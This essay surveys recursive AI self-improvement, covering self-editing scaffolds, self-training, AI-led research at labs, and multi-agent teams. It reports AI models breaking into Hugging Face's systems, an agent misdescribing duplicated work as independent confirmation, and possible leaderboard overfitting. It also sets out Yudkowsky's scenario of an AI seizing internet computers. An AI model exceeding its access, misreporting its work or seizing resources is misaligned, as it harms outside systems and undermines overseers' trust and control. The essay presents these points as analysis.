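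Two other systems loosen further restrictions. Hyperagents, from 2026, lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits it with gains in several fields. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only in limited periods, so that the standard the agents are judged by doesn't change too fast. A changing evaluator could keep the tasks demanding after the agents have mastered the old ones, but it could also become more lenient, in which case rising scores would be very weak evidence that the agents were improving.

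All of these systems need some test of whether a change helped, and language models are poor at providing one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe work by Huang and colleagues in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. Simple self-criticism, where a model comments on its answer and tries again, tends to stop helping after a few rounds. Software is convenient to start with because tests can run automatically, but progress there may not carry over to research whose results take months to judge.

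### Why gains with fixed weights should level off

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop, since better tools let him do more without changing his hands. They write the system as a pair (W, C), where W is the fixed weights and C is the changeable scaffold, and ask how far it can get by changing only C.

Let V be a measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. The gains cannot add up to more than the room left at the start:

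η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

A system that starts with a score of 0.6 out of 1 can gain at most 0.4 in total. If it gained at least 0.01 in every round, it would reach the maximum within 40 rounds, so in any longer run the gains must shrink towards zero. This follows from arithmetic alone and applies to anything with a maximum score.

The more interesting claim assumes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can make. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then reuse it in later rounds to make repairs it previously couldn't check. The claim also assumes a ceiling, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. If both assumptions hold, the agent may improve for a while without slowing down, because new tools keep making more changes possible, but it must level off at or below V*(W). Going further requires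 new weights or a new architecture.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they have proved neither assumption. The ceiling is plausible for an agent that relies on the same model for all its thinking. It is less clear for an agent that can write any program, because that agent could write a scaffold that trains a better model and calls it for the hard parts. W would stay fixed, but the system would become far more capable than W alone. The ceiling would then limit self-editing only in a narrow sense, because the agent could escape it by building a successor.

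The DGM's results fit the idea that a model's weights limit what a scaffold can do. The same evolved scaffold scored 33.0% with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two models had scored only four points apart in the original scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach did better than more rigid methods with a strong model but worse with a medium-strength one.

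Their own data are less informative about the ceiling. They gave two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and a stronger Sonnet, four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. From the second round to the fourth, the average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for Haiku, and from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for Sonnet. But the problems still unsolved in later rounds were fewer and harder, which would produce a decline anyway. The agents were also revising their answers in a scaffold they could not rewrite, so the experiment does not test how much they could improve by rewriting it.

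The team also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered fell during the session. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. Editing tends to slow as a job nears completion, whether or not a fixed model is involved.

They propose a better experiment but did not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: no tools, the ability to run tests, the ability to search code as well, and finally the ability to write new tools and keep them. Every version would face the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. If the share of tasks the agent solved within many attempts rose with each scaffold, that would support the argument that a better scaffold lets the agent solve more problems. If the share stayed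 flat, rewriting the scaffold would only help the agent reach the same solutions sooner.

Yudkowsky also expected the improvements from an AI's code changes to reach a limit eventually. His intelligence explosion only requires them to continue until the AI can design much better hardware. Benchmark scores for fixing software do not establish whether V*(W) is high enough for that in present systems.

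### Models that update their own weights

Changing a model's weights can raise the limit on its capabilities. In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues built in 2025, a language model generates its own training material, and a training program uses it to calculate new values for the model's weights. The architecture and basic training method stay fixed.

Other systems change weights in different ways. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe GENOME, which applies evolutionary methods to small sets of added weights, and RISE, which fine-tunes a model to revise its own failed attempts. By 2026 some researchers were building systems that change the scaffold and the model together. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites two such projects, HELIX and SIA. This removes the restriction that made the DGM resemble a human scientist, since both the tools and the model that uses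 them can now improve.

A model that trains on its own output risks model collapse, a danger that scaffold editing lacks. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from text produced by the last, the models gradually lose the variety of the original data. Rare facts and unusual phrasings tend to disappear first. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small share of model-written text can start the process, after which adding more data stops helping. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat collapse as a separate obstacle from poor self-knowledge, because it would affect even a model that understood itself perfectly.

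The danger depends on what the model learns from. When a program the model wrote passes its tests, the result adds information from outside the model, whereas an unchecked essay mostly repeats what the weights already contain. Self-training is therefore most promising in the same fields as scaffold editing, where the work can be checked reliably.

### Editing weights directly

In all these systems a training or search procedure changes the weights. The original picture of a seed AI suggests that the AI would instead inspect its own workings, find what is wrong and fix it. This is realistic with ordinary software, because a programmer can usually find the part responsible for a fault and read what it does. But a weight has no name or stated purpose. Each weight takes part in many computations, and any one ability depends on a great many weights, so changing a few to improve the model's arithmetic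 might also affect its French.

Training adjusts a model's weights without anyone having to understand what they do. A model that edited its own weights by hand would therefore have to do better than a method that already works well without such understanding.

Yudkowsky expected designed minds to be easier to improve than brains, which he called "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code". That description now fits trained networks almost as well. The LessWrong post *what do people mean by recursive self improvement* suggests that true self-modification may need a completely different family of learning algorithms, which nobody has invented yet.

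A bad edit can also damage the editor. The DGM can easily detect an agent that has lost the ability to edit code. An edit that left the model fluent but slightly worse at judging evidence would be harder to notice, and the model would then also be worse at judging its next edit. A backup of the old weights solves the problem only if something other than the edited model detects the damage, such as the old version or a set of tests that the new one cannot alter.

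### What better self-knowledge could change

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that present models lack introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate one's own operation and use the result to choose modifications. They start from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who began asking in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He thought that below some critical level of complexity each machine would build something simpler, while above it the process could become "explosive". A self-reproducing machine would need both working machinery and a description of that machinery.

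A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that programs can have such a description, so logic doesn't prevent a program from having enough information about itself to improve itself. For any computation on a program's code, there is a program that obtains its own code and carries out that computation on it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to construct a program that runs a simulated copy of itself. In principle, the program could alter the copy, see what happened and adopt the change if the copy did better.

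The theorem guarantees only that such programs exist, and language models are not obviously among them. A model does not learn the values of its weights by running, and its reports about how it reached an answer may be wrong. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that current models show only "quasi-introspection", such as some ability to monitor their own performance. They suspect this is partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings and a limited number of computing steps per word.

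Access is probably the easier problem. A developer could let a model open the file that contains its weights, but the model would not learn much from hundreds of billions of unexplained numbers. It needs a much shorter description that it can still use to predict what a change will do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang allow for a shorter description, since they do not require it to list every weight.

An AI would have large advantages over a neuroscientist in finding such a description. It could read every weight exactly, change one group of them in a thousand copies, give all the copies the same tests and restore the original afterwards. If it could predict the effects of edits well enough to beat ordinary training, it could repair a weakness without retraining the whole network, and would know beforehand which other abilities were at risk. No published system comes close to this, and the experiments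 would take a lot of computing power that the AI could otherwise use to train a better model.

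## AIs that build separate successors

An AI could build a new model in the way human developers do now, without understanding what most of its weights do.

### What a new model allows and costs

An edit to an existing model has to fit the parts that stay the same. Language models, for example, read text as fragments from a fixed list, and anyone who replaces the list must also replace the weights that depend on it. The builder of a new model can change the list, the architecture, the data and the training method together, which matters because some changes help only in combination. A larger network may do no better than a smaller one until it also gets more training data, so a system that tried one change at a time might reject the larger network.

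If a successor fails and someone notices before it takes over from the old model, the old model is still intact, and the builder loses only the resources spent on the attempt.

That cost can be large. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) report in *A-Evolve-Training* that a run takes minutes on a network with about 124 million weights, but weeks on a cluster of specialised chips for a model with 30 billion. They estimate that the larger run costs very roughly a thousand times as much. An AI can repeat the small run many times to check whether a gain was luck, but each repeat of the large one is another full training run. The builder also needs a trustworthy test of which model is better, and computing power alone does not provide one.

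### Who does the work now

AI systems already do part of the work at every step.

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggests hypotheses and next steps | Choose the problem and judge which results matter |
| Writing code | Writes most of the code at Anthropic and checks all proposed changes | Set the goals and review the code |
| Running experiments | Runs and debugs them, often without help | Define success and allocate computing power |
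| Pretraining | Speeds up parts of the process and traces faults | Choose the overall design and commit the chips |
| Post-training | Runs whole cycles on some models | Build the starting setup and choose the target |
| Evaluation | Scores results and finds errors | Decide what counts as better and what to release |

The evidence for this is uneven. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Many of the figures below come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its models looking capable, though it has also published some unflattering details.

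### Choosing questions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of research judgement. The company collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed the work up to that point to various versions of its language model, Claude, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

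The 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because they had chosen poorly in all of these cases. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude could give a useful second opinion, but a laboratory that always followed its suggestions would override many good decisions. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which project to start.

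### Writing code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

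In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra recommends a different measure, the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. By that estimate it would have missed the rest, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers. But human reviewers have become a bottleneck, and as long as changes need their approval, writing code faster helps only up to the speed at which they can read it.

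### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not imply that a real training run would become 52 times faster. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started with the same code.

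In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They had perhaps ten times the researchers' working hours, but they designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

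### Two open-ended projects

Both of those tasks came with a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without such a score. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

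Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance of chips for each project. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, although most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they abandoned these after small, weak experiments and settled for duller claims that were easier to defend. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed itself after five hours, and neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget. An AI reviewer built into the system rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds of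 revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent all its money in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The rejections were clear enough that bias probably doesn't explain them, but a newer model might do better.

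It is less clear how much this kind of research matters for building a successor. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress while people supply the occasional big idea. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential. But the agents' worst failing was not recognising when an approach had stopped working. Incremental research needs that judgement too, especially when each attempt uses a lot of computing power.

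### Pretraining

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the good ones. Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

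Google reported these figures itself, but running time is easy to measure and the company had little reason to fool itself about it. The feedback loop is real, since a Gemini model helped to train later Gemini models faster, but it is weak. If every generation cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 generations, and a faster training run does not by itself produce a more capable model.

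AI also helps keep training running. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little background, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken a person two or three days. Nobody has published an example of an AI pretraining a leading model from start to finish.

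### Post-training

AI has come much closer to running post-training on its own. In a small example from *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent post-trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first version copied the instructions and never gave an answer. The agent discovered this in a trial of 20 questions, changed the format of the training examples and trained the model again. This was a competent repair, but the final version scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points, which is only slightly better than the score of about 25% expected from guessing among four options.

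Shi and colleagues, at Amazon, tried something much larger. Their system post-trained a 30-billion-weight model for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. People first built a working training setup, and the system then ran four rounds without their help:

1. Eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of the setup. One left it unchanged, to measure how much scores varied by chance, while the others tried different changes to the data or training method.
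2. The agents trained their models, fixed faults and recorded the results.
3. A further agent summarised the round and looked up the scores on the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A supervising agent rewrote the search plan for the next round, under basic rules that it could not change.

The best score rose in every round and reached 0.86, placing the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The leading human entry scored 0.87. Because the agents used the leaderboard to guide their search, some of the system's score may come from fitting the leaderboard's particular puzzles. People had also solved many of the hardest practical problems when they built the setup. The resulting model solved logic puzzles but did not take over training the next model. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results at those sizes for comparison.

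In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this.

### Evaluation

In the later rounds of Shi and colleagues' experiment, the agents' internal test stopped being a good guide to the leaderboard score. The agents raised the internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94, partly by improving the model's work on equations, its most obvious weakness, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The supervising agent then asked instead for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score.

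Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. The agent responded well, but people had prepared it to do so by writing in its basic rules that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a sign of poor calibration. Without an outside score, the system would have had only its internal results, which were reaching record highs.

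No benchmark measures everything the builders of a general successor care about. They especially lack a way to measure whether it will choose good research projects over the next year, an ability that matters a great deal if the successor is to build another model.

### Whether a model can learn from its own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, turn this difficulty into a general objection. If a successor learns only to reproduce what its predecessor writes, perfect training would make it a copy of the predecessor. It would differ only if training were imperfect, and nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement.

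They support this with a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the first model's knowledge and Z a second model that learns only from the first. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the first model has the wrong date for a battle, training the second on a thousand of its essays will not correct the date.

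The loop therefore needs a criterion from outside the model's own output. Experiments can provide one, as can proof checkers and measurements of performance. A surprisingly small amount of outside correction may be enough. In a simple version of Zenil and colleagues' model, each generation learns from a mixture in which a share α comes from a correct outside source and the rest from the previous model. After n generations, the remaining fraction of the original error is

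(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(n + 1) of the error remains after n steps, so the error shrinks towards zero even though the outside shares do too. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains.

One reply is that developers do not train successors only to imitate the old model, since testing the old model's programs adds outside information. Computation can also make existing knowledge more useful. For example, a successor trained on a finished proof no longer has to search for it, even if the proof follows entirely from axioms the old model already had. Zenil and colleagues accept both points, and they do not insist on human involvement, since an AI that ran experiments and used the results to correct itself would satisfy them.

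Their objection is much stronger where the judge is another copy of the same model. A rising score may then mean only that the two copies agree more often. Anthropic's test of research judgement has this weakness, and so does its report that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, since Claude judged both. The company's check on well-chosen moments gives some reassurance, because the judge did prefer the human's choice. It would be more reassuring if people had judged a sample of the cases.

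### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index for the whole process of AI development, with a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

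Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide how to address it, then test and deploy a solution without human involvement. An AI that leads many tasks may therefore still be unable to build a successor alone.

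Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. The rise from under 1% is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the method, but the 26% figure could easily change under different rules for dividing work into tasks.

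OpenAI is pursuing the same kind of automation. In October 2025 it announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published an update on this work in early September. In the update, OpenAI also said it had paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

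### Whether research is moving faster

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey and for leaving unclear how much it believed the result.

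Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code (Kwa, 2026). Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes that an eightfold increase in code implies coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's own warning about the eightfold figure casts doubt on his main assumption.

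Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

This is compatible with large gains for individual researchers. Suppose AI sped up 90% of the work and left the other 10% unchanged. If the tasks had to follow one another and labour were the only limit, research would go twice as fast once AI made that 90% about 2.25 times faster:

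1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 2.25) = 2

A fourfold speed-up of the same 90% would make research about three times as fast. Either the true gain is well below what the staff reported, or they spend much of the time they save waiting for experiments and other people, and probably both are true to some extent. Researchers also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which raises their output but may not bring the next model any closer.

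Outside reviews have not resolved the matter. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised an internal survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that research could speed up substantially long before AI automated all of it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

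### The sceptics' reading of the record

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. In his account, systems in experiments improve for a cycle or two and then level off, and people conceive every important new architecture and set every objective. He adds that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reasons that if AI were automating its own development, each improvement should be getting cheaper.

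The MMLU figures are poor evidence because models have less room to improve as they approach a test's maximum score. The claim that gains level off after one or two cycles has not held up well either, since Shi and colleagues' system improved in all four of its rounds. El Louadi also finds no sign of acceleration, but Anthropic cites METR's measurements, in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. This is a real change in the trend, although larger budgets could have caused it without any help from AI.

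His point about objectives still holds. People chose the problem in Anthropic's supervision experiment, the competition in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and the research questions in Kirgis and colleagues'. No one has published a case in which an AI did most of the work of building a more capable general model that then built a better one with less human help.

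## Teams of AIs as designers

A laboratory could have many AIs work at once on designing a successor, whereas older writing on the intelligence explosion mostly described a single machine designing its own.

### One seed or many

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel say that an explosion absolutely requires an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, to become clever enough to understand its own design. They mention "seed AGI" as a name for such a machine but prefer the less dramatic "self-understanding, human-level AGI". Their chapter appeared in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, followed by a short reply from the futurist Peter Bishop.

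Bishop questions two of its assumptions. An AGI might build something better without understanding itself, just as people in this story built an AGI without understanding the design of their own brains. He also sees no reason for all the intelligence to be in one machine. A team of people with different kinds of expertise would probably create the first AGI, and he expects AGIs to work in teams too.

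The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In the online version of his article, Loosemore (2011) dates the start of the explosion to the moment when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". He also thinks a lone inventor is unlikely to outpace a team. Such a machine is joining a team, and the laboratory can then add more machines like it.

If Bishop is right about teams, an intelligence explosion could start with AIs that are only competent researchers, provided a laboratory gains enough from running a great many of them.

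### Copies, speed and specialisation

Raising and training each human researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a developer has trained an AI that can do research, a second one requires only a copy of the weights and some chips to run it on. The developer can also copy an agent halfway through a project, with all its notes, and have each copy pursue a different idea.

The number of copies depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, a developer could run ten billion copies, more than the human population, for every one it can run today. Even if spending did not grow, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall about fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000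 in ten years. They warn that more advanced AIs may each need much more computing power, and that developers may use a lot of the new capacity for experiments instead of running more copies.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. At these rates, AIs could go from doing a small share of the world's research to doing most of it within a few years, if they can do the work.

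Speed is a separate advantage. Loosemore distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better, and regards faster thinking as the more mundane and reliable improvement because engineers have been speeding up hardware for decades. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. But a developer can't always trade copies for speed. A language model produces its words one after another, so it is much easier to use ten times as many chips to run ten copies than to make one copy ten times faster.

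Copies can also specialise. A developer can give each one different instructions and tools, or fine-tune some for a particular job, such as finding faults in training runs. A human laboratory has specialists too, but it can't make dozens of copies of its best programmer and switch them to reviewing the next day.

### The stepping-on-toes exponent

Doubling the number of researchers working at once usually less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect and represent it with an exponent, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. If N researchers work at once, each s times as fast as an ordinary person, their rate of progress is

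s × N^λ

Doubling the staff doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

Suppose λ is 0.5. Then 10,000 researchers at normal speed do the work of √10,000, or 100. A team of 1,000 at ten times normal speed does the work of 10 × √1,000, or about 316. Both teams supply 10,000 researcher-years of labour a year, but the smaller, faster team makes more than three times as much progress.

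| Value of λ | 10,000 researchers at normal speed | 1,000 researchers at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 316 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 1,778 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Speed is outside the exponent because fast researchers do more of their work in sequence. In one year the 1,000 do what 1,000 ordinary researchers would do in ten, and at each stage they can use everything their colleagues have already found. This assumes that the whole laboratory speeds up with them. If each experiment still takes a week, a researcher who thinks ten times faster will spend most of that week waiting. Loosemore accepts that it may not be possible to speed up some experiments, though he thinks a clever enough experimenter could sometimes replace a slow experiment with several quick ones.

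The value 0.5 is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from the economists Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5 for human research, and reasoning by Ekerdt and Wu that it may be nearer 1 for AIs. λ could be higher for AIs because a growing human field usually has to recruit less able people, whereas every copy of a model is as able as the original. But copies of one model may think of the same ideas at the same time, which would make duplication worse.

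λ is hard to estimate from the recent history of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives the returns to research from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, where effort combines human researchers with computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Progress could lag behind effort because researchers duplicate work or because the easier ideas have run out, and these growth rates alone can't separate the two causes.

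### Duplicated work among agents

Experiments with small groups of agents show how the duplication happens. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), automated laboratories made up of language-model agents wrote papers on ways to raise an accuracy score and could read one another's results. A single laboratory reached 78.2% after 40 papers, and three working in parallel reached 79.8% after 120. The three reached each milestone sooner, but the extra 80 papers added only 1.6 points, partly because the laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas before seeing one another's results. Accuracy also gets harder to raise as it approaches 100%, so these figures can't be turned into a value for λ.

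*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes one case of duplication. Four agents were rewriting a software library in assembly language, a low-level programming language, and shared a log of their attempts. One agent made the program reject a certain kind of faulty input, which raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. A second agent then started from this version, and both agents independently chose the same next feature. They submitted it two minutes apart and got the same score, 8.74. The second agent filed its duplicate work as an "independent confirmation". It had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before the other had submitted anything.

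Reading the log more often would have helped a little, but two agents that start from the same program and reason similarly will often choose the same next step before either has anything to report. The proposed remedy is an adviser that assigns each agent a different task. As with a human manager, the drawback is that the team then depends on the adviser's judgement about which tasks are worth doing.

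### Whether improvement stays inside one project

The discussion so far has assumed that all the copies belong to one laboratory. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, or whether improvements would spread among many projects that trade with and copy one another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

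Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

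Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He doubted that even visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He also listed conditions that keep any competitor from getting far ahead, such as information leaks, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another. He thought the gains from farming and industry were less lopsided than those from the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

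Yudkowsky accepted the listed factors and added some of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity, together with early wins helping to secure later ones, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped the same engineers do somewhat better work, while an AI project could produce better engineers. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

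Yudkowsky also pointed out that competitors can all use the same good design at once, but not the same computers. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Leaked ideas would be of limited use to a rival without the chips to run them.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes a larger example from the software engineer Ramez Naam that supports Hanson's side. Intel uses huge teams of people and computers to design its chips, and better chips give it better computers for designing the next ones. This is a real feedback loop in what Naam calls a superhuman intelligence, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would again depend on the growth of the whole economy.

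Yudkowsky's best answer to Naam is his general point about economies, that Intel improved its engineers' computers but not the engineers themselves. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss, but copying AIs weakens it. Engelbart's team was small, while a developer with tens of thousands of AI researchers has something like a community inside one company and could find many of the small improvements without outside help. It would still lack the variety of a real community, whose members have different training and use the tools for different things.

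Leaks depend partly on what developers decide to publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on its research, which suggests that rivals could quickly use such knowledge, as Hanson would expect, and also that a company can choose to withhold it.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks both pictures give too much importance to agents that change themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that self-transforming agents have "no natural role in recursive improvement". In his model, many AI services each perform one kind of task. One might propose network designs, another write the training code and a third test the results. Services can also develop new services, and each new one can help make the next.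 The whole system improves this way, although no service edits itself or tries to become more capable.

Reviewing Drexler's work, the blogger Scott Alexander took this to mean that human researchers would still have to apply what the services found and build something new with it. He thought that someone could in theory automate every part of AI research, but that it would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. Contrary to his prediction, leading developers now openly pursue the automation of AI research. This doesn't weaken Drexler's main argument, which requires only that the research be automated.

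Alexander also reports that Drexler accepts that a self-improving general agent is possible and expects somebody to build one eventually. That doesn't settle whether such an agent would outperform the services. The services also might not stay separate. If a developer gives a planning service a budget, a memory and a standing instruction to produce better AI, and lets it use all the other services, the combination behaves very much like an agent whose goal is to improve AI.

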